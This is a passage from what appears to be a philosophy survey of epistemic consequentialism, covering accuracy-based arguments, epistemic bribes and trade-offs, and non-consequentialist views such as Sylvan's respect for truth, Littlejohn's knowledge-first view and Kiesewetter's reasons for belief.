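The reply also depends on their target set, the propositions on which Emily's accuracy is scored. They defend it with an example that involves no mind-reading. Ankita and Bojan are forecasting a week's weather. Ankita is certain that there will be one short storm, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan says there is no chance of rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score only the daily forecasts, Bojan's total penalty is 1 and Ankita's is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, so Bojan does better, although only Ankita predicted a storm. If we instead score three possibilities (a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday and no storm), her penalty is still 1.125, but his is 2.

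This is a good reason to score more than a few selected propositions, but it doesn't show that all propositions should count equally. Suppose Emily is wrongly certain that the first child is absent, and has a credence of ½ in each of the other ten propositions. Her average penalty over all propositions is 0.25. If she then learns the truth about all ten summerhouse children, her penalty doubles to 0.5, because she is now certain of many false combinations. It is hard to accept that someone with one fixed error becomes much less accurate by learning ten truths.

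Most of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions are also long combinations that nobody would consider. A veritist who gives trivial truths less weight could put most of the weight on the original eleven. If those carry more than about 65% of the total, accepting the full bribe again increases her weighted accuracy. Joyce and Weatherson respond that someone might have practical reasons to favour the propositions that stand out to her, but never epistemic ones. This response rules out the weights veritists hoped to use to explain why a scientific discovery is worth more than a phone number. Joyce and Weatherson accept that their argument does not work against people who use a narrower target set, including meteorologists who score rain forecasts day by day.

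### Fitting the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein agree that taking the bribe could make Emily more accurate, but deny that this makes the resulting credences rational. They rely on Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Desires are like the list, because we act to make the world match them, while beliefs are like the record, because they are supposed to match the world.

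On this view, an action is good to the extent that it brings about what the agent wants, while a state of belief is good to the extent that it fits the facts. If God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is valuable once it is true, but gets no epistemic value from causing the light.

Konek and Levinstein therefore assess the act of adopting credences p by a version of the causal rule, and the state of having them by Savage's formula. If c is the person's present credences and I(p, w) is the inaccuracy of p in world w, the expected inaccuracy of the act is:

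the sum over worlds w of c(w if she adopted p) × I(p, w)

For the state, the weight on each world is c(w). In ordinary cases, a person should prefer whichever of two states has the lower expected inaccuracy, calculated with these weights. She is epistemically irrational if she prefers another state to her own, or if she ought to prefer one given her evidence.

If Emily follows her evidence, her credences match the chances. Since the Brier score is strictly proper, she expects no other credences to fit the world as well as hers, so she is rational. If she takes the bribe, she has evidence that all eleven children are or soon will be on the grass. She should therefore prefer a credence of 1 in all eleven propositions to her own credences, which makes her irrational. Switching to those credences wouldn't improve her accuracy, because each summerhouse child's chance of coming out would fall to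 ½. But on Konek and Levinstein's view, rationality depends on which credences best fit the world as it is, not on what would happen if she changed them.

They accept that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but they regard this as a practical judgement. We could also assess reading a sister's diary by how much accuracy it would produce, but nobody is epistemically irrational for leaving it closed.

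The formula for states doesn't by itself yield a verdict against the bribed Emily. If she really has credence 0 in the first child's presence and 1 in the other propositions, she expects those credences to be perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called Deference to Chance. If a person knows the chances given her evidence, and her credences differ from them, she should use the chances to estimate how accurate a set of credences is. Emily's evidence includes the fact that the child is there, so by this principle she should judge her own credences inaccurate. Konek and Levinstein concede that the principle isn't fully general, because it gives the wrong answer when a bribe requires false beliefs about the chances themselves. The verdict also depends largely on an assumption about what Emily's evidence is, and that assumption doesn't follow from the goal of accuracy.

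Konek and Levinstein's theory has other problems. It doesn't tell people what to do, except in the loose sense that some acts lead to rational states. It permits any credence in Leap, and in some cases it permits no credence at all. Suppose an employee's boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below ½. Whatever her credence is, she should prefer a different one. They reply that some situations can make rationality impossible, and that practical decisions can have the same problem.

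A more basic worry is that Emily can follow her evidence while knowing that she would have been more accurate if she hadn't, which makes it unclear how following the evidence is a means to accuracy. Konek and Levinstein compare two ways to give your partner a present she wants. You could find out what she wants and buy it, or you could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may produce a match more reliably, but in the wrong way. The comparison is persuasive, but someone who refuses to use the pill cares about more than whether the present matches the desire. If accuracy is the only epistemic good, it is harder to say what else Emily should care about.

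### Whether the standard arguments are about consequences

The worry about means and ends comes from Carr, who doubts that the usual accuracy arguments are consequentialist. Her objections to Joyce's kind of dominance and to Savage's formula apply to both the Imps case and the handstand case.

In ordinary decision theory, one option dominates another if it would lead to a better result whatever the facts outside the agent's control. In this sense, taking the bribe dominates following the evidence on Greaves's eleven propositions. If Emily takes the bribe, her total penalty will be 1, whereas if she follows the evidence, it will be 2.5 however many children come out.

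Joyce's kind of dominance compares two sets of credences even in worlds where the person has neither. In a world where the first child is on the grass and the other ten stay inside, the bribed credences would have a total penalty of 11, and those that follow the evidence would have 2.5. Taking the bribe therefore doesn't dominate following the evidence in Joyce's sense. But Emily could never have the bribed credences in that world, because they would make the other ten children come out.

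The same problem affects expected accuracy. If someone knows the value of something, her expected value for it should be that value. Emily knows that if she takes the bribe, her total penalty will be 1. But Savage's formula, applied to the credences she has when she follows her evidence, gives the bribed credences an expected penalty of 1 + 10 × ½ = 6. This cannot be how inaccurate she expects to be if she takes the bribe. Carr concludes that the standard rules assess sets of credences as mathematical objects, not as anyone's state of mind.

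A defender of Joyce's version might say that it rules out only credences that are logically guaranteed to be less accurate than some alternative, whereas the handstand and Imps cases depend on peculiar facts about teachers and children. Carr answers that credences can also affect their own accuracy as a matter of logic. Joyce's rule permits a person to be certain that it is raining and also certain that she doesn't believe it is. She is then bound to be less accurate than if she had the same opinion about the rain and was right about her own mind.

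Carr prefers to keep conditionalization and the laws of probability and to give up the aim of accuracy. Those norms therefore have no explanation until someone finds another reason to use Joyce's kind of dominance or Savage's formula.

Konek and Levinstein's view suggests such a reason. A set of credences represents the world, and we can assess how well it fits a given world even if nobody there has those credences. This makes sense of Savage's formula, but it doesn't fully answer Carr, because a person who wants accurate beliefs still has no obvious reason to care how well her credences would fit worlds in which she doesn't have them.

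### Belief and experience

Konek, Levinstein and Carr all treat Emily's influence on the other children as crucial. In *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* (2022), Wolfgang Schwarz argues that it isn't. He compares Emily with a man in an example by David Christensen. The man has many beliefs about fish and meets an expert on fish at a party. He has a device that finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree and replaces his belief with the expert's. Christensen thinks it would be epistemically rational to use the device, and Schwarz is inclined to agree.

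Using the device could also mean giving up some true beliefs to gain others. To keep the man's beliefs consistent, it would have to change more than one of them. If he once saw a picture of an emperor angelfish with green stripes, the device might remove his true belief that he saw it, along with his false belief that the species has green stripes. It might also add many true beliefs about other fish. Schwarz asks why this exchange seems acceptable when Emily's does not.

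One possible reason is that the man doesn't know which beliefs he will lose. But Schwarz argues that this makes no difference. If it is rational to use the device without knowing, it should also be rational to use one that first shows him the changes and lets him choose whether to continue.

Schwarz's explanation is that the bribe would make Emily's beliefs conflict with her experience. She would see a child but be convinced that no child was there and that nothing was wrong with her eyes. This would be irrational even if her beliefs had no effect on the other children. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, are known to have difficulty explaining why beliefs must also fit experience. Schwarz thinks accuracy-first theorists inherit this problem and concludes that Savage's decision theory cannot solve it. He seems right about the formula alone, since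 Konek and Levinstein can condemn the bribed Emily only because they count the child's presence as part of her evidence.

However, the conflict with experience cannot be the whole explanation. Schwarz also imagines that Emily would come to believe, falsely and without evidence, that she had taken a drug that makes her hallucinate children. Her beliefs would then fit her experience. He thinks they would still be irrational, though he is less sure. The fish enthusiast might likewise acquire a false belief without evidence, if the expert was wrong about something and the device made the enthusiast forget using it. Using the device still seems acceptable to Schwarz if the enthusiast would also gain many equally important truths.

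The remaining difference he finds is that beliefs about whether our senses are reliable matter far more than beliefs about fish. Many truths about whether children will come out to play do not make up for a false belief that one's senses are unreliable. A consequentialist can agree and give that belief more weight, but this only increases the number of children needed to make the offer worth accepting. If the belief counts a hundred times as much as a belief about one summerhouse child, accepting the offer improves the total score on Greaves's scoring method once there are more than 400 children.

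## Accepting the trade-offs, or confining them to inquiry

Some consequentialists think it is rational to accept offers like Emily's. Richard Pettigrew defends this position in his chapter of the 2018 collection *Epistemic Consequentialism*. He rejects Konek and Levinstein's way of excluding such trade-offs because he thinks nobody should care about the norms it produces. Sylvan, in *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, highlights Pettigrew's related claim in the same chapter that we must allow trade-offs if we want epistemic rationality to matter. If rationality is worth having only because it makes our beliefs accurate, Emily can ask why she should mind being irrational when irrationality would make her beliefs more accurate.

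### Explaining the intuition away

Pettigrew admits that this conclusion is counterintuitive. He offers an error theory, which explains why people would find it wrong even if it were right. Two lines of equal length can look unequal if they have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and once we know why, their appearance is no longer evidence about their length. If our reaction to trade-offs has a similar cause, it is not evidence against consequentialism. According to Sylvan, Pettigrew also provides empirical evidence for his explanation.

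Pettigrew (2024), in *Daniel J Singer’s Right Belief and True Belief*, describes another error theory, from Singer's 2023 book. On this theory, what we believe rarely affects whether that belief or any other is true, so we come to assume that "truth begets truth" and use the rule of thumb that it is right to believe something if it is true. Our intuitions about cases where a fairy or a funding body rewards error come from this rule, which works in the vast majority of cases but fails in these.

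Singer's rule of thumb does not fit the survey evidence very well. Most of Andow's participants objected to an assumption made without evidence even when it was true. They should have approved of it if they were simply approving of truth. The rule that we should believe what the evidence supports is a better candidate. It is also nearly always a good guide to truth, so a consequentialist can make the same argument with it.

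However, this argument is not decisive, because an implausible theory could be defended in the same way. Suppose someone claims that a belief is justified whenever most people share it, and we object that a popular superstition is not justified. She could answer that unsupported beliefs are usually unpopular, so we have learned to distrust them even when they are popular. Nobody would be persuaded, because we have no other reason to accept her theory. Similarly, an error theory can protect consequentialism from an objection only for someone who already has a good reason to be a consequentialist.

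Talbot tries to supply such a reason by developing his point that the ordinary rules of belief need a defence. A person with evenly balanced evidence may be able to choose which side to believe, and strong evidence can fail to move her until she decides to accept it, so she can ask why she should follow the rules. Talbot also compares these rules to moral ones. If everyone agrees that a moral rule doesn't matter in some case, we have reason to reject it for that case and to reconsider the principle behind it. He thinks the same is true of the rules of belief when the truths at stake are worthless. Once we ask what makes the rules worth following, we have to be willing to revise them. In a 2014 paper, he had distinguished evidential reasons for a belief from non-evidential reasons that promote truth.

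This is a good argument for asking what the rules are for, but it doesn't show that the answer must be accuracy. Some philosophers also deny that the rules need a defence. Horowitz, in the same collection, treats some of them as basic constraints on rationality. She compares epistemic consequentialism to attempts to restate a non-consequentialist moral theory in consequentialist terms, which formalise the theory without justifying it. A consequentialist who accepts Horowitz's view can adjust the theory to forbid trade-offs, but can no longer claim that it explains why we should respect the evidence.

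### Right beliefs and blameworthy believers

Singer's main defence is to apply consequentialism only to terms that assess a belief, such as "right" and "ought", and not to terms that assess the believer for holding it, such as "praiseworthy", "blameworthy", "rational" and "justified". Epistemologists often use the two groups interchangeably. On his view, a belief is right if, among the options available, it leads to the best overall balance of true beliefs over false ones, counting everything the person will believe in future.

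Suppose you can plainly see a mug of tea in front of you. If you disbelieve that the mug is there, the Truth Fairy will make nearly all your other beliefs true, now and in future, and if you believe it, she will make nearly all of them false. Singer holds that belief is the *correct* attitude, because the mug is there, but that disbelief is the *right* one. He finds this much less absurd than the verdict critics usually attack, that you would be justified in disbelieving it.

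He also argues that we accept some trade-offs in ordinary life. If a seven-year-old who wants to design spaceships can't yet follow the theory of relativity, we think it right to teach her Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false but will help her understand relativity later. But this seems to be a judgement about what her teacher should do. The child has no reason to doubt her teacher, so most theories would count her belief as justified anyway. Berker's cases are different because the believer has no good grounds for the belief.

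Pettigrew raises a more general difficulty. When a person knows all the relevant facts, the right belief and the rational belief naturally seem to be the same. You know exactly what the fairy is offering, so if it is right to disbelieve in the mug, it should also be rational, and we are back to the absurd verdict. Singer replies that calling people rational or irrational is part of a social practice of praise and blame that encourages habits of belief that lead to truth. We may therefore have good reason to criticise someone for believing against her evidence, even on the rare occasion when she is right to do so. Pettigrew wonders why this practice would work unless the people we criticise took us to be saying that something is really wrong with their beliefs.

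Someone who understood Singer's theory could accept the fairy's offer, be told that she was irrational, and agree that we had reason to say so, without thinking that she should have acted differently. Singer can accept this, but it means that his defence only changes how we describe the trade-offs that the theory permits, without reducing their number.

Julia Driver suggests a similar view in the 2018 collection, based on Peter Railton's "sophisticated" consequentialism in ethics. Railton's consequentialist judges actions by their results but doesn't try to calculate those results each time she acts, because people who do often get worse results. Similarly, a person who worked out the effects of each belief before adopting it would waste time and make mistakes, so she should develop good habits instead. As Talbot explains, Driver's consequentialist would endorse the beliefs of someone who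 makes a successful trade-off but might criticise her character or her way of reasoning. Sylvan notes that this idea gets much of its appeal from the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, and he asks whether belief has a true parallel. It isn't obvious that it does, because thinking about whether a belief is true doesn't usually make it false, whereas thinking constantly about whether you are enjoying a party can spoil the party.

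Nancy Snow uses the distinction between beliefs and believers against consequentialism. She discusses adaptive misbeliefs, which are false beliefs that help the people who hold them, such as an inflated sense of one's own worth. In one of her cases, a person facing a surprise attack is more likely to fight off the attacker if she believes she is fit enough. According to Sylvan, Snow concedes that the belief might be justifiable at that moment but denies that it is intellectually responsible, because the person could have prepared earlier and avoided needing a false belief. This criticism applies only to people who could have prepared, and Emily had no warning about the children.

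### Judging methods of inquiry

Other philosophers keep consequentialism but restrict its scope. In another chapter of the collection, Joyce applies it only to credences that a person is prepared to use. He thinks accuracy is valuable because credences guide our actions, and that nobody would or should be willing to act on the credences that result from a trade-off. If Emily has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her, she should be happy to give away a ticket that pays £100 if there is. If she would rather keep the ticket, Joyce calls her credence a "sham" with no epistemic value, so the bribe gains her nothing. But a bribe that really changed her mind would make her willing to give the ticket away. Joyce can say that she *should* not be willing, but the obvious reason is that she can see the child, which again relies on her evidence rather than on the value of accuracy.

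In *Epistemic Consequentialism as a Metatheory of Inquiry*, Andersen and Kappel (2024) apply consequentialism to how people investigate questions and leave justification to other theories. They distinguish backing evaluations of a belief, which are about whether the person's evidence or the process she used supports it, from outcome evaluations, which are about the epistemic good that comes of holding it. The belief that wins the Truth Fairy's reward is unjustified because it has no backing, but it may still be right in terms of its outcome.

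They give four examples of trade-offs within an inquiry:

- A reader can answer her question only by working through a large literature of mixed quality, and she will pick up some false beliefs on the way.
- A student can understand a difficult theory only if she is convinced that it is true, so she goes to a charismatic teacher who convinces her without good grounds. Understanding it will let her answer a different question.
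- Two detectives divide their work, and one of them investigates the less likely suspect.
- A doctor with too many papers to read looks only at randomised trials, although she knows that some of the other papers contain good evidence.

These cases are realistic, but only the student's is much like Berker's. The second detective doesn't have to believe that his suspect is guilty, and the doctor ignores evidence without believing anything against it. The reader's false beliefs may each be well supported when she forms them. So the examples show that good inquiry involves some epistemic loss, which few critics would deny, but most of the examples don't show that it requires unjustified belief.

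Andersen and Kappel assess combinations of "decision procedures", which include rules, habits, character traits and ways of choosing evidence. They think a person should adopt whichever available combination leads to the best result. They don't assess each step of an inquiry separately, because a step has no definite value apart from the steps that follow it, just as a chess move is good or bad only as part of a sequence. On this account, intellectual virtues are traits that have good results in inquiry, so a trait can be a virtue in one setting and not in another. They cite a finding by Kahan and Corbin that more open-minded Americans hold more extreme beliefs about climate change, on both sides of the debate.

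They leave open whose beliefs should count. The detectives do best as a team if one takes the less promising lead, so perhaps an inquirer should sometimes help others form true beliefs even if her own end up less accurate. Dunn's chapter in the 2018 collection describes a similar conflict. Research on group discussion suggests that groups reach better conclusions when members stick to their initial opinions until they have debated them. But Dunn shows that each member would have more accurate beliefs in the long run by becoming less confident before the debate starts. Each member therefore has an epistemic reason to lower her own confidence and let the others stick to their opinions.

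Trade-offs between inquiries raise another difficulty. Andersen and Kappel measure success by a single target proposition, and they imagine a demon who offers someone the best possible result about her target along with a million false beliefs about other things. They suggest that the offer is worth accepting relative to her inquiry but not relative to other inquiries, and that there may be no answer to what she should do overall. If we instead count everything she will ever believe, she would be wrong to look up the price of a trip to Paris when she could learn more from a few random Wikipedia articles.

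By the same reasoning, the grant-seeking scientist should believe in God for the sake of her research but not for the sake of her inquiry into whether God exists. This view resembles the proposal to give each proposition its own value, and it avoids Berker's objection only by refusing to combine the goals. Andersen and Kappel don't refuse consistently, because they say that if truth fairies existed, the right procedure would be to accept one false belief in return for a vast number of unrelated truths. That verdict requires adding up results across inquiries, which they declined to do in the demon's case.

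### Useful beliefs and justified beliefs

In *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, Wrenn also starts from methods of inquiry but wants to explain justification too. Wrenn separates cross-propositional trade-offs from self-promotion, in which holding a belief makes it more likely to be true, as with the chess master who recovers because she expects to. Berker had argued that nearly every consequentialist theory is open to cases like the scientist's if it counts gains on other propositions, or to cases like the chess master's if it doesn't.

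Wrenn answers both by judging a belief by its origin, not its effects. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery is one in a million, or two in a million if she expects to recover. Her optimism doubles the chance that she is right, but it doesn't justify her belief, because deferring to her doctors would be far more reliable. The scientist's later discoveries are irrelevant for the same reason. Wrenn still considers this a consequentialist view in Berker's broad sense, since what makes a method good is that it tends to produce true beliefs.

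Wrenn's view is close to the reliabilism of Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, but it restricts which truths count in a method's favour. A woman might conclude that every number she considers is prime, while her mind also produces 99 true beliefs each time that various other numbers are not prime. At least 99% of the beliefs her process immediately produces are true. But she asked about only one number each time, and for numbers up to a million, her answers are right less than 8% of the time. Wrenn therefore counts only a method's answers to the questions put to it. This seems a clear improvement, because it stops irrelevant truths from improving a method's record. But right answers about some numbers can still make up for wrong answers about others, so a reliabilist needs another reply to Berker's man who thinks no number is prime.

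Wrenn's account also bears on the charge that reliabilists make a fetish of justification. If the scientist talks herself into believing in God, her belief is unjustified because she used a bad method, but Wrenn calls it "epistemically prudent" because it helps her discover so much. An action can be mixed in the same way, as when someone acts from malice and happens to benefit everyone. Wrenn thinks this describes the case more accurately than a non-consequentialist could, since the belief is good in one way and bad in another.

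But a non-consequentialist can agree that the belief is useful to the scientist's research, as Piller does when he calls such a belief a means to truth. The two sides disagree about whether its usefulness is a reason to hold it. Wrenn replies that we can settle what to believe only by considering what is true, not the consequences of believing it. We can, however, decide to spend every Sunday at a church that we expect to convert us. Wrenn allows that it may be prudent for the scientist to act in a similar way to acquire the belief, so the trade-off can still be defended as advice about how to act.

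### The blades of grass

In 2003, Thomas Kelly raised a different objection to explaining the rules of belief by our goals. There are many truths that nobody has any reason to seek, such as the number of blades of grass on a lawn. Yet someone who counts them and gets 40,312 ought to believe that this is roughly the number, even if she never wanted to know. A football fan who has recorded a match may not want to know the score, but if a neighbour shouts it over the fence, she has good reason to believe it.

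A consequentialist might answer that everyone has the general goal of believing truths. Kelly distinguishes wide goals like this one from narrow ones, such as finding out where a certain bus stop is. But a wide goal seems to give us too many reasons, including a reason to go out and count blades of grass. Singer accepts that the count would have some epistemic value but says that people nearly always have better uses for their time. His view oddly implies that a person with nothing better to do ought to count the grass.

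Hilary Greaves avoids this result by restricting the theory to epistemic acts, meaning the adoption of credences. Counting the grass is a practical act, so the theory doesn't require it. But once someone has counted, she has to adopt some credence about the number, and the one that fits her evidence has the highest expected accuracy. Greaves's restriction is nearly the reverse of Andersen and Kappel's, since she applies consequentialism to belief and leaves inquiry to practical reason.

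Her reply works for the blades of grass because counting them and believing the result are separate. It doesn't help with bribes, though, because Emily is choosing which credences to adopt. It is also unclear why someone who cares about accuracy when she forms credences shouldn't care about it when she decides what evidence to gather. One possible reason is that gathering evidence takes time and money, which people also need for other things. Andersen and Kappel similarly treat the cost of an inquiry as a practical matter.

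### Believing a hypothesis in order to test it

Belief and inquiry are harder to separate when believing something is itself a step in an inquiry. Suppose a researcher's evidence gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2. An experiment would succeed with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, but it will take a year, and she knows she will give up unless she is convinced of the hypothesis. She spends a few weeks with an enthusiastic colleague until her credence reaches 0.9. The table shows her credence after the experiment and her expected Brier penalty then, calculated with the original probability of 0.2.

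| What she does | Credence if the experiment succeeds | Credence if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | – | – | 0.16 |
| Experiments, then conditionalizes from 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experiments, then conditionalizes from 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Her conviction helps only if she can set it aside when the results arrive. If she can't, she ends up less accurate than if she had never run the experiment, and after a failure she still thinks the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true.

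If she can, the exchange makes her more accurate in the end, and Greaves's restriction doesn't exclude it. Visiting the colleague is a practical act, but raising her credence to 0.9 is an epistemic one, and it leads to a lower penalty. To forbid the exchange, a consequentialist who limits the theory to credences would also have to ignore what those credences bring about, as Konek and Levinstein do.

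The verdict also depends on when we measure her accuracy. During the year of the experiment, her expected penalty is 0.65, compared with 0.16 if she had kept to her evidence. If that year counts, she would need to hold her better-informed credence for about six years to make up for the loss. Singer would count the whole period, whereas Andersen and Kappel count only the end of the inquiry. They could therefore approve of a sacrifice that he would call wrong.

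Most researchers don't face this choice, since they can test a hypothesis hard without believing it, as the second detective does with his suspect. Those who do face it can ask both how well the evidence supports a belief and whether holding it will help them find out the truth. The researcher has to keep track of how well the evidence supports her belief because she needs her original credence to interpret the results. Andersen and Kappel's student doesn't need to, because she isn't investigating the theory she talks herself into. She could believe it for the rest of her life without any loss by their measure of success. Andersen and Kappel can still call her belief unjustified, but only by relying on a theory of backing that their consequentialism doesn't provide.

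## Respecting truth instead of promoting it: the non-consequentialist alternatives

A theory of justification doesn't have to be consequentialist. Several philosophers agree with consequentialists that what matters about a belief is its relation to the truth, but deny that beliefs are justified by how much truth they bring about.

### Promoting a value and respecting it

Someone who takes promises seriously keeps the ones she makes, rather than trying to maximize the number of kept promises. Kiesewetter (2024), in *Epistemic Normativity Without Epistemic Teleology*, points out that if she did try to maximize it, she would have a reason to promise things she was going to do anyway, to raise the total. She would also have to break a promise whenever this would lead two other people to keep theirs. Philosophers call this the difference between respecting (or honouring) a value and promoting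 it.

A person who respects promises may also promote promise-keeping, for example by teaching her children to keep their word. But she does this because promises matter, and she won't break a promise in order to do it.

Sylvan (2012), in *From Teleology to Rationality's Insignificance (and Back)*, adds that people can esteem, protect or preserve what they value. A philosopher can therefore explain what we ought to do in terms of what is good without being a consequentialist, because the right response to something good may not be to produce more of it.

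### Justified belief as respect for the truth

Sylvan, in *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism*, applies this distinction to belief. Like the veritists, he thinks accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value. But he holds that we should first of all respect accuracy, and that beliefs are justified because they show that respect. He calls the theory Epistemic Kantianism.

Sylvan uses "respect" in roughly the sense of Stephen Darwall's recognition respect, which is giving a thing its proper weight when deciding what to do. A driver can respect the speed limit in this sense without admiring it. To give accuracy its proper weight, a person must respond to signs that something is true, and Sylvan distinguishes several ways of doing so. A juror who is convinced for no good reason that a witness is lying, and reasons carefully from there, respects the truth weakly, because her verdict fits what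 she already believes. A juror who follows the evidence respects the truth strongly, and her belief is justified even if the witnesses have fooled her. If the defendant also did what the evidence indicates, and the juror is responding to the facts that show it, she has something like knowledge.

Strong respect for the truth requires believing something because of the evidence. A juror who reaches the right verdict because she dislikes the defendant's face has not respected the truth at all, even though her belief happens to match the evidence.

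The scientist's belief in God fails this test because her evidence is against it and the grant is not evidence that God exists. She may try to make discoveries, but not by a method incompatible with respecting the truth. Sylvan can therefore answer the charge of justification fetishism, because someone who follows the evidence out of respect for the truth still has that reason to follow it when an unjustified belief would lead to more truths.

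Justification stays connected with truth because respecting the truth means following signs of it, which is why, Sylvan says, reliability and expected accuracy matter. But he gives fundamental value to accuracy as an ideal, not to each true belief. He can therefore say that there is something epistemically bad about Hal's true belief that he is fatally ill, because Hal has no medical reason for it.

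The theory also avoids the problem of trivial truths. Sylvan compares the view that we should create people and treat them well with the view that we need only treat existing people well. Similarly, he thinks we have a duty to make sure of the beliefs we have, not to acquire as many accurate ones as possible. Nobody has to memorise the Wichita phone book, but someone who believes something about a number in it can still be at fault for believing it carelessly.

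Sylvan agrees with consequentialists that a justified attitude is the best one available, but he means "best" as in "the best chess move". Checkmate is the best move even if losing will make your opponent so determined that he wins every later game. Likewise, the scientist's future discoveries don't make belief in God a better answer to the question of whether God exists.

### Knowledge and good toasters

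Littlejohn, in *The Right in the Good*, denies both that we should promote accuracy and that accuracy is the fundamental good. He thinks the point of belief is to let facts guide what we do, think and feel, and that only knowledge can do this. Suppose a machine is feeding you false experiences, and you smile because one of them makes you believe that your sister has been promoted. By coincidence, she has. Your belief is true, but her promotion is not your reason for smiling, because you have no connection to it.

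On this view, knowledge is good because it does what beliefs are supposed to do, just as a good toaster does what toasters are supposed to do. If you need only one toaster, having two good ones is no better than having one, and if you have nothing to toast, it may not matter whether you have any. Some toasters are good and others are bad, but that gives us no reason to rank situations by the number of good toasters in them. Littlejohn thinks it is equally mistaken to rank a person's options by how much knowledge each contains.

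In his own example of a trade-off, someone believes that Donald Trump will never be the Republican nominee and that she will never change her mind about this. As the evidence comes in, her first belief looks less and less likely to be true. But if she ignores the evidence, she can keep her knowledge that she will never change her mind. A consequentialist has to count the loss of that knowledge as a drawback of being reasonable.

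Littlejohn also argues that consequentialists can't avoid the problem by counting knowledge instead of true belief. If you know something, it is rational for you to believe it. Whether you know it depends on things like how easily you could have been wrong, not on whether the belief belongs to the set with the most knowledge in it. So a belief that amounts to knowledge can be rational even if every set containing it ranks low for total knowledge, which means the ranking can't determine whether a belief is rational.

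He adds that if knowledge were simply good, we would regret passing up such exchanges even when some rule forbade them, and he thinks we don't. This is less convincing, because the scientist could reasonably regret the discoveries she will never make while being sure that they would not have justified her in believing in God.

Littlejohn calls his view teleological because he thinks belief has a function, and non-consequentialist because that function isn't something to maximise. Sylvan doubts that these fit together, since a function is something to fulfil and an aim is something to bring about. He also points out that a toaster that is good here might be useless in a world with different laws of nature, whereas the beliefs of someone deceived by a demon about everything would still seem good as long as they fitted her experience. Littlejohn can answer the first point, because a toaster's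 function sets a standard for toasters without giving anyone a reason to make more toast. The second is harder for him, because the demon's victim knows almost nothing about her surroundings and Julia doesn't know her birthday, so their beliefs fail by the standard of knowledge, however reasonable they are.

### Bargains as self-deception

*Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant's formula of humanity* (Andow, 2023) starts from Kant's principle that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves as well as in others, as an end and never merely as a means. For Kant, humanity means the capacity to choose and pursue ends. Andow argues that people who accept epistemic trade-offs fail to respect this capacity in themselves.

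Andow first considers people who believe things on a whim. In one of his cases, a fairy may die whenever a child stops believing in fairies. Tatiana, the last believer, keeps believing despite overwhelming evidence because she feels like it. She doesn't know that her belief is helping to keep the last fairy alive, and so making itself more likely to be true. But Andow says she is still using her reason to satisfy a whim, at the risk of a false belief that will later mislead her.

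The scientist's case is harder for him, because knowing more would help her pursue her ends. He compares such bargains to a training programme that slightly weakens one skill and greatly improves the others, which hardly shows disrespect for oneself. He answers that the bargain requires paternalistic self-deception. Suppose you want to go down a steep water slide but are afraid, and a friend tells you to sit at the top until you feel ready, knowing that the slide is so slippery that you will go straight down. The friend has helped you do what you wanted but bypassed your judgement about how to do it. The scientist does the same to herself. To win the grant she must come to accept that God exists, while the part of her that made the plan knows that she is accepting it for the money.

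These trade-offs pass Kant's other well-known test, which is whether everyone could act on the same principle. Andow observes that if everyone accepted such trade-offs, people would be better informed and more useful to one another.

The comparison with deceiving others is doubtful, however, because the scientist agreed to the plan before she carried it out, whereas your friend never asked to be deceived. Andow's principle may explain why the scientist shouldn't set out to acquire the belief, but it doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with the belief once she has it. If a hypnotist made her believe in God without her consent, she would not have disrespected herself, but her belief would be just as unjustified.

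### Epistemic value as a placeholder

In his MIT dissertation, *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) defends the teleological view that a justified belief is one formed in a truth-conducive way. He thinks Berker's objection succeeds only against philosophers who accept too close a comparison with ethics. In ethics, "the good" names something worth bringing about, but according to Gélineau, "epistemic value" is only a placeholder and doesn't name a substantive value. Someone who explains justification by truth-conduciveness is therefore not committed to promoting true belief, and has no reason to let the scientist's discoveries make up for her error.

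Respecting truth instead of promoting it removes the pressure to add up truths, but we still have to decide which truths count when we ask whether a way of forming beliefs is conducive to truth. Whatever we think about value, our verdict on the man who thinks no number is prime still depends on how we describe his way of forming beliefs.

It also leaves open why anyone should care about being justified. Gélineau addresses this later in the dissertation by dividing the norms of belief into those explained by the value of truth and those that come from the proper functioning of the mechanisms that form and revise our beliefs. He rejects the idea that all of these norms rest on how useful truth is to a community. If they did, he argues, they could permit trade-offs between one person's beliefs and another's, and they would give no satisfying answer to what an isolated person should believe.

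### Reasons that don't depend on value

Kiesewetter thinks value does not explain our reasons for belief. He imagines a patient who reads in a waiting-room magazine that Stella Starlet, a minor celebrity she has never heard of, has bad skin. The patient now has excellent reasons to believe this, though believing it seems to do no good. If reasons for belief came from the value of true belief, she would have no reason to believe it.

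If we say that every true belief is worth having, however trivial, then we apparently have reasons to change the world to suit our beliefs. A man who wrongly believes his fence is green would have a reason to paint it green.

Kiesewetter considers whether Sylvan and Littlejohn can avoid these problems by denying that epistemic value calls for promotion. He objects that this is ad hoc unless they explain why something so valuable gives us no reason to produce more of it. They might reply that a justified belief is good only as a belief, as a chess move is good only as a move. He then asks why we should respect that sort of goodness, since we have no reason to make a good chess move unless we have some reason to play chess.

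He also argues that no theory of this kind can give the right sort of reason. A person can't rationally come to believe in God by reflecting that the belief would respect the truth, any more than by reflecting that it would win her a grant. Sylvan can partly answer this, because his juror's reasons are what the witnesses said, and she doesn't have to think about respect, which is supposed to explain why their testimony matters. Kiesewetter would say that a reason explained by the value of the belief is still the wrong kind.

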